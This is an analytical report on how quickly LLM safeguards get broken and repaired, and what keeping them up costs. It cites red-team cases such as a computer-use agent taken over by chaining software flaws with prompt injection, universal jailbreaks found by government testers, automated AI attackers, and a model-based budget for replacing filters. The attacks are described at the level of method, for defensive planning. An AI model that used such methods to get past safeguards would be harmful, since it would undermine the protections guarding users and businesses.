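The fastest case involved an agent that could use a computer for its owner. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two ordinary software flaws in the product. CAISI's testers first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, but when they combined the flaws with a prompt injection, they could take control of the agent's computer about half the time.

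OpenAI doesn't say which part of this chain it fixed within the day. Repairing the software flaws would have stopped the attack even if the model remained as easy to mislead as before, so the one-day fix is weak evidence of how long it takes to make a model or classifier resist a new method. Each flaw looked harmless on its own, so people sorting reports could underestimate the danger by judging such flaws separately. Anthropic's draft severity scale allows for this by letting reviewers raise the score of a jailbreak that becomes worse in combination with other open problems.

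The work on biological safeguards was slower and more thorough. From May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August, the UK AI Security Institute attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again. The teams met about once a week. The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, which led to changes in the product's code, corrections to how OpenAI enforced its policies, and more training for the classifiers. Some of the reports concerned settings that let harmful text in or out unchecked, which testing the classifiers alone would not have revealed.

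By the end of testing, the institute could still find universal attacks, but these required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings during development. OpenAI had turned off account bans for the testers and let them read the reasoning of its internal monitoring models. An outsider who set off as many warnings would probably have been banned before finding such an attack.

Anthropic probably needed less than 18 days to train the new classifier for Fable 5, because that period includes a review with the government. But Amazon's researchers had written their report before the controls began, so the time since the discovery was longer than 18 days. Anthropic has since promised to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock and to start on preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind. It gives no deadline for a finished fix.

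At the other extreme, Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that even companies that listen don't promise to act and set their own schedules for fixes. Published response times are likely shorter than average, since they come mostly from developers describing collaborations they are proud of.

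### How broad a fix is

A fix can block one wording, block a whole method, or remove the weakness that the method exploits. In the shop example, a developer could add the visitor's exact message to a blocklist. A better filter would recognize the same trick in other words. The developer could also take the discount code out of the system prompt, so no message can extract it.

Three kinds of retest can distinguish these fixes:

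| Retest | Fix blocks the wording | Fix blocks the method | Fix removes the weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the original text | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Use the same method in new words and on new tasks | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Let people look for new methods with the same goal | Works | May work | Fails |

The easiest test of a fix is to resend the original attack text, and every fix in the table passes. Anthropic reports that its new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and that the remaining answers may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. This is good evidence that Anthropic solved the reported problem, but it doesn't indicate how long a researcher would need to find a different technique. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine programming.

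Someone other than the engineer who made the fix needs to run the middle test, because that engineer will tend to think of variations the new filter already covers. In Tensor Trust, where amateurs repaired their own defenses, attacks from the same family as the one that broke the defense still worked 22% of the time after the repair.

Because attacks don't work every time, a developer must repeat an attack many times to check whether a fix has stopped it. Suppose an attack worked 50% of the time before the fix and now works 10% of the time. Five attempts would all fail 59% of the time, so a developer who stops after five could easily conclude that the attack no longer works. To show with 95% confidence that its success rate is below 5%, the developer needs about 60 failures in a row, by the 3/n rule for a run of n failures. A script can run these tests in minutes and repeat them after every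 later update in case the weakness returns.

Only people or strong automated attackers can do the last test, and it's easy to skip when a release is near. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI updated its safeguards several times after the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for hacking requests. The institute could not verify how well the final version worked. In such a case, we know at best how long it took to fix the reported attack.

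David C doubts that prompt injection can be fixed for good, which suggests that developers will mostly be limited to blocking attack methods. To remove a weakness, they may have to take away a tool or some data, as the shop does when it stops letting the assistant issue refunds.

### Rapid response from a few examples

If no defense lasts, a developer can try to respond faster. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a developer could block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples of it. The paper compared five methods, all of which use a model to write many variations of each observed attack. The best method then trains an input filter on these variations.

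Given one example of each attack strategy, this filter cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kinds more than 240-fold, and of attacks that differed from the examples more than 15-fold. A success rate of 60%, for instance, would fall to 0.25% for the familiar kinds and 4% for the less familiar ones. An attacker would then need an average of 400 attempts with a familiar kind of attack, or 25 with a less familiar one.

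These are large gains for so little data. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite this kind of work against Google's position that jailbreaks need long-term effort to fix. But Peng and colleagues tested the updated filters on attacks from existing strategies, with no human attackers adapting to them. The 15-fold figure is a better guide to what a developer can expect, though it may still be too optimistic against a determined attacker.

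Two cases suggest that rapid response keeps part of its benefit against human attackers. In LLMail-Inject, nobody beat the combined defenses on GPT-4o-mini after the organizers updated them, partly with attacks from the first phase. In OpenAI's work with the UK AI Security Institute, repeated fixes made universal attacks harder to find but did not eliminate them. Neither case isolates the effect of rapid response, because the defenders changed several things at once. An experiment could isolate it better by randomly assigning new attackers to the old or the updated filter and comparing the two filters' survival curves.

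### Models that developers can't patch

A developer that runs its model on its own servers can change the filters for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model, which people download and run themselves, can only publish a better version.

Whether people install the better version depends on who is attacking. In prompt injection, the person running the model is the victim and has good reason to update. Reflection wrote a short policy for Beam that tells the agent to ignore instructions in the material it reads. The policy cut the success rate of Reflection's fixed attack from 3.1% to 0.3% on one set of tasks. It is part of Reflection's software for running agents, so people who use Beam with other software have to add it themselves.

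In a jailbreak, the attacker is the person running the model and will keep the old copy, so an attack that works on that copy will keep working for as long as anyone wants to use it. The attacker may not need a jailbreak, because removing the model's trained refusals takes few resources. The UK AI Security Institute mentions early evidence that leaving some harmful material out of the training data can keep a model from learning dangerous skills, though how well this works in practice is unclear.

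Attackers can also practice on an open model indefinitely without being monitored or banned. This helps them more against some products than others. The attacks that had broken the open Qwen model often worked on weaker models but never on Claude Opus 4.5.

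## Converting attack effort into days of useful life

Knowing that one expert needed 30 hours to break a filter doesn't tell a developer whether it will last a week or a year, because that also depends on how many hours comparable attackers spend on it each day. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) proposed that analysts first estimate breaches as a function of effort, then effort as a function of time. They worked only on the first estimate, partly because effort over time is hard to observe and varies between applications. It is also hard to estimate for language models, because contests supply plenty of data on effort per break but almost none on how much effort a real product attracts.

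### From hours to days in four steps

The developer first chooses which kind of break matters, such as one leaked discount code or a universal jailbreak for biological weapons. This choice can change the estimate more than any later step. For one model that Davies describes, experts needed 30 times as long to break the defenses against biological misuse as those against other harmful requests.

The second step is to estimate how much effort this break takes, using a survival curve so that failed sessions count too. Let R(e) be the curve's value at e hours, the chance that an attacker hasn't succeeded after e hours of work.

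Next, the developer estimates the daily supply of comparable effort. For a product already in use, the developer can add up the time that accounts with several blocked messages were active. These hours have to be of the same kind as the hours in the second step. Dividing a crowd's total hours by a supply of expert hours would overstate how long a defense lasts, by a factor of almost 60 in Anthropic's last bounty. Logs also miss people practicing on an open model at home, though Littlewood and colleagues count practice on a different system as effort.

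Finally, the developer combines the estimates. If m attackers each spend h hours a day and work separately, the chance that the defense is still unbroken after d days is

S(d) = R(h × d)^m

because all m attackers have to fail. If the chance of a break is also the same in every hour, the average life is

days = average hours to a break / (m × h)

Both inputs are uncertain, so the result has to be a range. The simplest way to get one is to draw values for effort and supply at random from their plausible ranges, calculate the days, and repeat this a few thousand times.

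### What a constant hazard predicts

The same method works with attempts instead of hours. With a constant chance p of a break per attempt, the median is the point where (1 − p)^n, the chance of n straight failures, falls to one half:

median attempts = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − p)

At the success rates from Gray Swan's 2026 contest, the median number of attempts needed for a first success is about 138 for Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5% success rate) and about 8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%).

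Dziemian and colleagues point out that even a 0.5% attack success rate matters for an agent that reads thousands of outside texts a day. Suppose an agent reads 2,000 web pages and emails a day, and one in a hundred contains an attack as good as those in the contest. At 20 attempts a day, the median time until an attack succeeds would be about a week with Opus and less than half a day with Gemini.

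These estimates are too simple. The contest's success rates count repeated wins with the same attack, but a defense's useful life ends at the first win. The rates also average over scenarios that differed enormously in difficulty.

### Easy and hard targets under one average

The median of 138 attempts is misleading because it combines 13 scenarios in which participants broke Opus 4.5 with 24 in which they didn't. If participants spread their 12,000 attempts evenly, about 4,200 went to the 13 broken scenarios and produced roughly 60 breaks, which is a rate of 1.4% and a median of about 50 attempts. The other 24 scenarios withstood about 7,800 attempts, so their average rate is probably below 0.04%, which means a median of at least 1,800. At 20 attempts a day, the first group would last two or three days and the second at least three months. This split exaggerates the difference somewhat,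 because it sorts the scenarios by their results and some of the 24 may have gone unbroken by luck, but hardly any real task would have a median near 138.

An attacker who can choose among all the agent's tasks will look for the easiest one to attack, so the product lasts only as long as its weakest task. A shop that uses the agent for a single task needs only the estimate for that task.

Mixed difficulty also makes it risky to extrapolate from early attempts. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, examined repeated automated jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful requests. For each single request, the chance that all attempts had failed fell exponentially, as a constant hazard predicts. Averaged over all requests, progress was much slower. Once attackers have broken most of the requests, the share still unbroken after k attempts is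 roughly

a × k^(−b)

where a and b depend on the model and the type of attack. If b is 0.3, for example, halving the unbroken share takes ten times as many attempts, and halving it again takes another tenfold increase. The slow decline comes from a small number of very hard requests. One model, Llama 3 8B, had no such requests, and its curve fell much faster.

Schaeffer and colleagues therefore recommend estimating how single-attempt success rates vary between requests and calculating the curve from that estimate. In their tests on simulated data, this predicted b with about a tenth of the error of the usual method, which fits a line to the averaged curve. The approach suits scripts that make independent attempts, but it suits people less well because they learn from failures.

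### Mixed skill and the first break

Differences between attackers have a similar effect. Suppose that 10 experts each have a 5% chance of a break in every hour of work, and 90 beginners each have a 0.1% chance. In the first hour, the pooled hazard is 0.59%. After 50 hours, an average of fewer than one expert and about 86 beginners have yet to succeed, so the pooled hazard has dropped to 0.14%, even though nobody has tired.

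A developer who applied the later hazard to 100 new attackers with the same mix of skills would expect a 13% chance of a break in the first hour. The true chance is 45%, and the ten experts alone would have a 40% chance. The number of skilled attackers therefore matters far more than the total number, so a developer who can estimate only one should estimate the number of skilled attackers.

Learning can push the hazard the other way. *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* uses data from intrusion experiments to divide an attack into three phases: learning about the system, trying standard attacks, and inventing new ones. The model predicts few successes in the first and last phases. If attacks on language models follow the same pattern, a test that stops during the learning phase will make a defense look stronger than it is, and a test that stops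 after the standard attacks may miss new ones that a patient attacker can invent.

### Two defenses at 20 hours a day

If skilled attackers spend a combined 20 hours a day on a product, a defense that takes an average of 7 hours of work to break lasts about 8 hours, and one that takes 3,000 hours of work lasts about 150 days.

Chance alone can change the second figure a lot. If the hazard is constant, the 3,000-hour defense has a 10% chance of breaking within 16 days and a 10% chance of lasting more than 345. The median is 104 days, which is below the average because a few very long lives pull the average up.

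A defense's useful life also depends on how the attackers divide the 20 hours. If each attacker needs seven hours to learn how the defense works before succeeding, twenty people who each spend an hour a day will succeed on the seventh day, while two people who each spend ten hours a day will succeed on the first. Dividing total effort by daily supply ignores this difference, so the formula with R(e) is better when there is enough data to use it.

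The next table shows how the life of the 3,000-hour defense changes when the supply of effort and the attackers' skill each vary tenfold in both directions.

| Hours of attack a day | Attackers a tenth as productive | As productive as in the test | Ten times as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15,000 days | 1,500 days | 150 days |
| 20 | 1,500 days | 150 days | 15 days |
| 200 | 150 days | 15 days | 1.5 days |

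Useful life ranges from a day and a half to 41 years. The 7-hour defense would last at most 35 days under any of these assumptions, so its developer can plan for it to be short-lived without knowing much about the attackers.

The extreme combinations are unlikely if the two errors are independent, because both errors would have to push the estimate in the same direction. If the tenfold ranges are 90% ranges and both errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the combined 90% range is about 6 days to 11 years. But the errors may well be related, because a famous product launch or a large prize attracts both more people and better ones. This makes short useful lives more likely than calculated here.

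The effort estimate can be just as uncertain when it rests on few breaks. If testers spent 3,000 hours and found one break, the 95% confidence interval for the average effort runs from about 540 to 118,000 hours. At 20 hours a day, that is between 27 days and 16 years. Ten breaks in 30,000 hours would narrow that range to between 82 and 313 days. Littlewood and colleagues advised researchers to start with systems of modest security, because only those are breached often enough to study. Stronger language model defenses likewise yield fewer breaks, which makes it harder to estimate how long they will last.

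### Whether contest results apply to real attackers

Contests probably make attackers look faster than they are. Participants often start with details of the target that a real attacker would have to spend time finding. Contests also give quick feedback, and the organizers don't ban people for failing. A real attacker who sets off too many warnings can lose an account or face prosecution. Littlewood and colleagues treat such losses as part of the attacker's reward, which determines whether an attack is worth the effort.

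Many real attackers can also switch to another model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a post by FAR.AI, argues that someone refused by one model will probably try several others. The best-protected models may therefore face less attack effort than their fame suggests. This doesn't help the shop, because attackers can't get its discount code anywhere else.

On the other hand, contest participants have much less to gain than some real attackers, such as an intelligence service or a fraudster who can repeat a false refund hundreds of times. Gray Swan's 2026 contest had a prize pool of $40,000, according to Dziemian and colleagues, or less than $90 per participant. Participants also stop when the contest ends, whereas a determined attacker may continue for months. Real attackers also have options that contests exclude, such as bribing an employee.

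Even an attacker's failed attempts can be valuable. Littlewood and colleagues describe an attacker who has ruled out most of the possible passwords and could sell that knowledge to someone else. A list of methods that a filter reliably blocks could similarly save another attacker time.

The hardest difference to account for is that a contest records a success immediately, whereas a thief has good reason to hide one. The shop could go on counting days of useful life long after someone had started using the discount code. However, a secret attack doesn't help other attackers, who still have to find their own. If the shop can tolerate one thief using an attack secretly but not many people using a published one, secrecy makes the defense last longer.

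Contests probably exaggerate how quickly attackers would break an ordinary shop's defenses, because few skilled people will risk prosecution for a discount. They could easily understate the speed of attacks on a product that guards large sums or dangerous knowledge. Comparisons between defenses tested under the same rules should apply outside contests better than the absolute hours do, since many of the differences between contests and real attacks affect both defenses alike.

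### What human data is worth when attackers use AI

Most of the data on human attackers comes from people who wrote attacks by hand, sometimes with the help of simple scripts. An attacker can now have a model write the attacks, read the responses and try again.

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had three AI models attack each other and themselves in 21 scenarios, 945 times in total. Depending on the defending model, the attackers succeeded in 0% to 1% of cases on the first attempt and in 7.9% to 16.8% within 15 attempts. This increase is limited evidence of learning, because 15 independent attempts with a 1% chance each would produce at least one success 14% of the time.

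A second experiment, on three scenarios, provides better evidence. Attackers given 15 attempts succeeded in 13 of 36 cases when they could see their earlier attempts and the responses, and in none when they could not. Automated attackers can therefore adapt, as people do, so a hazard estimated from their first attempts would be too low.

Success also depended on the attacking model. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 17% of its attacks and GPT-5.4 in 5%. Jain and colleagues didn't compare the models with people, and they note that attacking models refuse to try some strategies that people would use.

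Older comparisons of automated and manual attacks are hard to interpret. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites a study of 1,674 people in which automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) found that manual solutions were faster when they worked, with a median of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 minutes for automated ones. But people were more motivated to automate challenges they found very hard to solve by hand, so the two methods faced different problems.

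*AIRTBench* (2025) reports a much larger gap in speed. On one fairly easy challenge, people took 41.6 hours on average and AI models took about a minute. The human figures probably include time when nobody was working, since the average for the slowest challenge is 2,440 hours, or more than 100 days. The models never solved that challenge, so their speed on easy problems is weak evidence of how soon they would break a hard defense.

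AI assistance changes every term in the estimate except the choice of break. Effort per break is no longer measured only in human hours, and FAR.AI measures it in dollars. Its toolkit found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at a cost of $58. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that one would cost more than $14,000. An attacker who spends $100 a day would need less than a day for Grok and at least 140 days for the other two. These figures assume an attacker with little skill. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

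The supply of effort changes even more, because a program can run around the clock and one person can run many copies. Beginners are also harder to separate from experts when they can run an expert's program. The automated attack in AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* cheaply beat two of the strongest deployed defenses, although it took experts months to develop and ran on accounts exempt from bans.

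The estimate also goes out of date faster. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models and found that attack success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. A fixed defense could therefore become easier to break each time a better attacking model appears. The same paper suggests that people may eventually become ineffective attackers. That hasn't happened yet, since Gray Swan's participants still broke even the most resistant model in November 2026.

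Human data is still useful for finding strategies that models won't try and for comparing how well defenses hold up against inventive people. When used to forecast how many days a defense will last, it is best treated as an optimistic estimate and checked against a strong automated attacker. If AI makes each hour of attack ten times as productive and also increases the number of hours tenfold, the 3,000-hour defense lasts a day and a half instead of 150 days.

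Usage limits then become one of the most important parts of the calculation. If an automated attack needs 100,000 messages and the product allows each account 200 a day, one account would need 500 days, but 100 accounts would need only five. For such an attack, the developer has to estimate how many accounts an attacker can open and how quickly the product bans them. None of the contests measured either of these.

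## Budgeting for the replacement of defenses

A developer has to decide how much to spend on the next defense and when to switch to it, without knowing whether the current one will last days or years. Suppose a shop's AI assistant can issue refunds, and a filter stops visitors from talking it into refunds they aren't owed. The shop has five options, which it can combine.

The shop can replace the filter on a schedule. This works even if nobody notices when a filter breaks, but the shop will often discard a filter that still works. If it waits until it detects a break, it wastes no good filters, but thieves can steal until someone notices. A tested spare, a different filter that is ready to switch on, shortens the recovery. But the shop has to pay for the spare before knowing whether it will be needed, and the spare can go out of date before it is used.

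Adding a layer makes successful attacks rarer. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak defenses, sorts them by when they cost money. Some add to the cost of training, which the developer pays once. Others need one or more extra model runs for each message, which the developer pays for as long as the layer is in use.

The shop can also change the system so that a successful attack does less harm, for example by capping refunds. A cap limits the damage even from attacks nobody has thought of, but it makes the assistant less useful.

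### How often to replace a defense

The shop's dollar figures in this section are all invented. Each replacement costs K = $20,000, including tests. While the filter is broken and the shop hasn't noticed, thieves take L = $5,000 a day. The hazard h is constant at 1/40 per day, so a filter lasts 40 days on average. The shop installs a new filter every t days, and no attacker has a working attack against it yet.

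The chance that a filter is still unbroken after s days is e^(−hs). Adding this up over the interval gives an average of (1 − e^(−ht))/h unbroken days. Thieves take L on each of the remaining days, so the average cost per day is

L + [K − L(1 − e^(−ht))/h] / t

When the interval is short compared with the filter's average life, the chance of a break is about ht, and a break comes halfway through on average. The daily cost is then about K/t + hLt/2, which is lowest when the two terms are equal:

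t ≈ √(2K/(hL))

For the shop this is √320, or about 18 days. The exact optimum satisfies

e^(−ht) × (1 + ht) = 1 − hK/L

and comes to about 21 days.

| Days between replacements | Cost of replacements per day | Losses to thieves per day | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $2,860 | $410 | $3,270 |
| 14 | $1,430 | $780 | $2,210 |
| 21 | $950 | $1,110 | $2,060 |
| 30 | $670 | $1,480 | $2,150 |
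| 60 | $330 | $2,410 | $2,740 |
| 90 | $220 | $3,010 | $3,230 |
| Never | $0 | $5,000 | $5,000 |

Any interval from two weeks to a month keeps the cost within about 7% of the minimum. Estimates of h are very uncertain, but errors in them have a limited effect on the schedule. The best interval would be about 14 days if filters lasted 10 days on average and about 39 days if they lasted 160, so a 16-fold difference in the estimate changes the interval less than threefold.

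Scheduled replacement never pays if K is at least L/h. A new filter saves the shop at most $5,000 for each day it stays unbroken, or $200,000 over an average life of 40 days. If filters lasted only four days on average, a new one would save at most $20,000, which is what it costs. A new filter would also save no more than it costs if filters lasted 40 days on average but the thieves took $500 a day or less.

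With a constant hazard, an old filter that is still unbroken is as good as a new one. Replacing it on a schedule helps only because someone may have broken it secretly. If the shop replaces filters only after breaks, and takes D days on average from a break to a working replacement, its daily cost is

(K + L × D) / (1/h + D)

This comes to $1,000 a day for a delay of 5 days and $1,400 a day for 10 days. Waiting for breaks costs as much as the best replacement schedule when the delay equals the schedule's interval, about 21 days. If monitoring costs little, waiting is cheaper for a shop that can notice and repair breaks faster than that. A spare filter that cuts the delay from 10 days to 5 saves $400 a day. However, monitoring usually misses some breaks. If it catches half of them immediately and always misses the rest, the shop should still replace any filter that is about 30 days old.

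The hazard, meaning the chance that a still-unbroken filter is broken in a given period, may change over time. If attackers gradually learn how a particular filter works, the hazard rises, and replacing the filter before it is broken can be worthwhile because attackers lose their progress. But a filter that has survived a year of serious attacks is probably one of the stronger ones, and replacing it with an untested filter risks ending up with a weaker one.

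The model also depends on losses building up day by day. A thief needs to copy a customer database only once, and adding a new filter the next morning doesn't undo the theft. To limit that kind of loss, the shop has to make breaks rarer or keep the assistant from accessing the database.

### Replacements that share the old weakness

An attack that worked on the old filter may also work on its replacement, though we have assumed so far that it doesn't. If each replacement independently has the same chance r of being vulnerable to a known attack, the shop needs 1/(1 − r) replacements on average to stop that attack.

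| r | Replacements needed on average | Total cost per day on the 21-day schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $2,060 |
| 0.5 | 2 | $3,190 |
| 0.9 | 10 | $5,120 |

The last column assumes that an attacker who has broken one filter secretly tries the same attack on the next. When r is 0.9, the schedule costs more than never replacing the filter, and no other interval would make replacement the cheaper option. Scheduled replacement can save money only if K/(1 − r) is less than L/h, which for the shop means an r below 0.9.

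The assumption that replacement filters fail independently is optimistic. A team that trains every filter on the same examples will tend to repeat its mistakes, so the second replacement is more likely to fail against an attack that got past the first.

### Measuring r before deployment

To estimate r, the shop can collect the methods that have broken its present filter and try each one on the candidate. It should count fifty rewordings of one trick as a single method and try each method several times. A skilled tester should also get an hour or two to adapt each method, as a real attacker would. The share of methods that work after adaptation is a better estimate of r than the share that work unchanged, and it will usually be higher.

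If 12 of 30 methods still work, r is about 0.4, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.23 to 0.59. That estimate is precise enough for the shop to conclude that replacement can be worth its cost. Even if none of the 30 worked, r could be as high as 0.1.

The attack methods used to test a spare filter must not come from the data used to build it. Cunningham and colleagues tested their classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from attackers whose work was not used in training. They measured how similarly their probe and each separate classifier ranked these exchanges by suspicion. The same calculation is a cheap first test for a spare. A spare that ranks attacks differently from the present filter is less likely to share its weaknesses, provided it is strong enough on its own.

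For protective instructions in a prompt, r is probably high. Nasr and colleagues found no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that succeeded with such instructions and without them. Most working attack methods will therefore probably survive when a developer replaces one set of instructions with another.

### What the FlipIt game adds

The equation for the shop's best interval also appears in work on stolen passwords and keys. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) describes a game in which an attacker and a defender compete for control of a resource. Either player can take control at any moment for a fixed cost, but neither learns what the other has done until making a move. Each wants to hold the resource for as long as possible without spending too much on moves.

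In one version, the defender moves at random times with a constant average rate. The attacker's best interval between moves then satisfies the shop's equation, with the defender's rate in place of h and the attacker's cost per move in place of K/L. If the defender moves often enough, the attacker does best by not playing.

A regular schedule fails badly in the game if the attacker can find out when the defender last moved, because the attacker can then move right after the defender and hold the resource almost all the time. In *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues therefore criticize the common rule that employees must change passwords every 90 days, and recommend random intervals. In simulations by van Dijk and colleagues, the defender did better still by waiting a fixed time plus a random delay after each move.

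Attackers can easily tell when a developer has replaced a filter, because their old attack stops working. The shop could vary the time between replacements from two weeks to a month at little cost. But keeping the dates secret helps less than it does in FlipIt, because a FlipIt player can take control instantly, while a new filter may take weeks to break. *When to Invest in Security?* (2017) mentions later versions of the game in which attacks take time and attackers can see the defender's moves.

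A defender can also make attacks unprofitable. Bowers and colleagues give the example of a company with 10,000 cryptographic keys. Stealing them all costs an attacker $10,000, and each stolen key earns the attacker $4 a year, so the attacker needs three months to recover the cost. The company can remove the profit by changing its keys slightly more often than that. This costs about $4 per key per year, while a stolen key would cost the company $200 a year.

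Suppose an attack on the shop's filter costs $3,000 to find and earns $100 a day, so the attacker needs 30 days to break even. If r is the chance that a working attack survives a replacement of the filter, the attack lasts an average of 1/(1 − r) intervals between replacements. When r is 0, replacing the filter more often than every 30 days makes the attack unprofitable on average. When r is 0.5, the shop has to replace it more often than every 15 days, and when r is 0.9, more often than every three days. This calculation doesn't apply to hobbyists, who attack for fun, or to people who copy a published attack for free.

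FlipIt's biggest weakness as a model of language model defenses is that each defensive move restores full control. This is realistic for passwords, since a new random password has nothing in common with the old one, but it assumes that r is zero. Control is also all or nothing, as *BG-FlipIn* (2025) makes explicit in restating the game, whereas a jailbreak may work on only some requests and only some of the time. *FlipThem* extends the game to several resources, which is somewhat closer to a layered system. The original game has only one attacker, so it leaves out what happens when someone posts a working attack publicly.

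### Defenses that keep moving

A moving-target defense changes its configuration often so that attackers can't rely on what they have learned. Rashid and Such (2023), in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, tested several that protect malware detectors by switching between models or regenerating them. They queried each defense, in some tests with no more than 100 samples, and trained their own models to imitate it. They then looked for attacks that beat many of these imitations, and those attacks often beat the real defense too.

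The defenses that held up better changed their behavior more and used different kinds of model. Moving between similar models helps little because an attack on one tends to work on the next, which is again the problem of a high r. Rashid and Such also found that attackers could discover when some defenses would change, because those defenses changed after a fixed number of queries. They recommend changing at times that don't depend on users' activity and adding a way to detect attacks in progress.

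The advice about different kinds of model probably applies to language models too, because attacks often transfer between similar ones. The measured success rates don't apply, because malware detectors judge a fixed list of program features and the attacks on them were automated.

Some moving defenses change a small part of the prompt on every request. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) puts randomly chosen markers around the user's text so that attackers can't predict where it ends. The markers come from a fixed pool, so an attacker who learns one can reuse it later. *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (Dorzhiev and Liu, 2026) instead generates new markers for each request.

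On Llama 3.3 70B, the new markers cut the success rate of one attack from 88% to 38%, in 100 attempts with each version. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash the same attack fell only from 45% to 38%, which could easily be chance. The added delay is negligible. (The paper's figures imply 2.7 microseconds in one place and 2.7 milliseconds in another, but a model takes far longer than either to reply.)

Constantly changing the marker probably didn't cause the improvement on Llama. No marker leaked in these runs, and the attack was a fixed text that didn't adapt based on earlier requests, so it couldn't have exploited a reused marker. The new markers also look different from the old ones, and the model may follow them better. Testing one unchanging marker in the new style would settle this.

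Fresh markers are still worth having because replacing one takes almost no effort. If an attack depends on knowing the marker, r is close to zero. For instance, when an attack got the model to reveal its marker, that marker was useless on the next request. Changing the marker does little against attacks that work whatever the marker is, so their r is close to one.

### What a larger bounty buys

Bounties can supply warnings of breaks and new methods for measuring r, but raising the rewards brings diminishing returns. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) studied what happened after Google raised rewards in its main program in July 2024, roughly tripling them for the most serious flaws. Over the next six months, the program received about 13 more valid flaws a month, an increase of 37%. Wang and colleagues found no firm evidence that the higher rewards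 caused this overall rise.

Even if they did, the extra flaws may have been expensive. In the extreme case where the average payment also tripled, Google would have paid about four times as much for 37% more flaws, and each additional flaw would have cost more than eight times the old average payment.

Reports of high-value flaws did increase, partly because experienced participants turned to more serious targets. The number of newcomers didn't rise, but a few of them were highly productive. Similarly, a few people achieved most of the breaks in the contests against AI agents. A developer with a limited budget should therefore raise the top reward for the break it fears most before paying more for everything. Anthropic did something similar in its later bounties, shifting money towards universal jailbreaks and adding 5% for each extra answer that came close to the detail of an unguarded model.

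Fixing a jailbreak may leave similar jailbreaks working, whereas Google can permanently remove a software flaw by correcting the code. Researchers may therefore never run out of jailbreaks to report to a language model bounty program. A developer can still track how many new methods it learns about for each $10,000 it spends. Once most reports repeat known methods, the money will do more good if the developer spends it on a better spare defense.

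### A budget for 90 days

The next table shows what the shop might spend if it keeps a spare filter ready and replaces its filter after breaks, with an average delay of five days. At one break every 45 days, it should plan for two breaks in 90 days.

| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Spare development | Two filters at $8,000 | $16,000 |
| Red-team hours | 60 hours per filter at $150 an hour | $18,000 |
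| Regression tests | $3,000 per filter | $6,000 |
| Monitoring | A half-time reviewer and software | $30,000 |
| Bounty rewards | Three at $5,000 | $15,000 |
| Computing | 100,000 messages a day at $0.0005 | $4,500 |
| Wrongly blocked users | 50 a day at $2 each | $9,000 |
| Losses during breaks | Two breaks of five days at $5,000 a day | $50,000 |
| Total | | $148,500 |

The first three items make up the $20,000 cost of replacing each filter. A 21-day schedule without monitoring or a bounty would cost about $199,000, including computing and wrongly blocked users. The shop spends $45,000 on monitoring and rewards to save about $95,000 elsewhere. This advantage disappears if the average delay exceeds 12 days, so the shop should time its response in a drill before relying on it.

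Sixty red-team hours are too few to prove that a filter is strong, because even if testers find no break, the true rate could be one break per 20 hours of similar work. To show with 95% confidence that the filter lasts an average of 300 hours before a break, the shop would need 900 hours without one, at a cost of $135,000. It would learn more from 60 hours by having the same testers attack both the current filter and the spare, then comparing how long each takes to break.

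Regression tests should replay stored attacks and ordinary requests through the whole product, because faults outside the filter can also let harmful text through. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a team relying only on synthetic tests can end up with a defense fitted to those tests, which is one reason to keep paying human attackers.

The computation a layered defense needs depends mainly on the layer that processes every message. In the two-stage system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the small first classifier accounted for about 77% of the total computation. They estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

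The cost of wrongly blocked users is the easiest to leave out because it doesn't appear on any invoice. At $2 per user, this cost is minor for the shop. But if a stricter spare defense blocked 1% of messages instead of 0.05%, it would rise to $180,000, more than the rest of the budget.

### When to replace early and when to stop

On the 21st day of the shop's schedule, there is a 41% chance that someone has already broken the filter. The expected loss has then reached $2,060 a day, the average daily cost of the whole schedule. The same threshold applies when new evidence suggests a hidden break. Without good monitoring, the shop should replace the filter early if that evidence raises the chance of a break above about 40%. If the shop instead replaces the filter after breaks, at a cost of $1,000 a day, the threshold is closer to 20%.

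Several events could justify early replacement:

- A tester reproduces a break of the kind the filter is meant to prevent.
- Someone tries to redeem a fake discount code that exists only in the system prompt.
- Accounts that the filter used to block often stop triggering it and start receiving refunds.
- A method that works on a similar filter becomes public, and also works on the shop's.
- Stored attacks that used to fail begin to succeed after an update to the model.

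The shop should test the spare filter against the attack before switching, if it knows what the attack is. Without that test, it may spend $20,000 on a filter that the attack can already get past.

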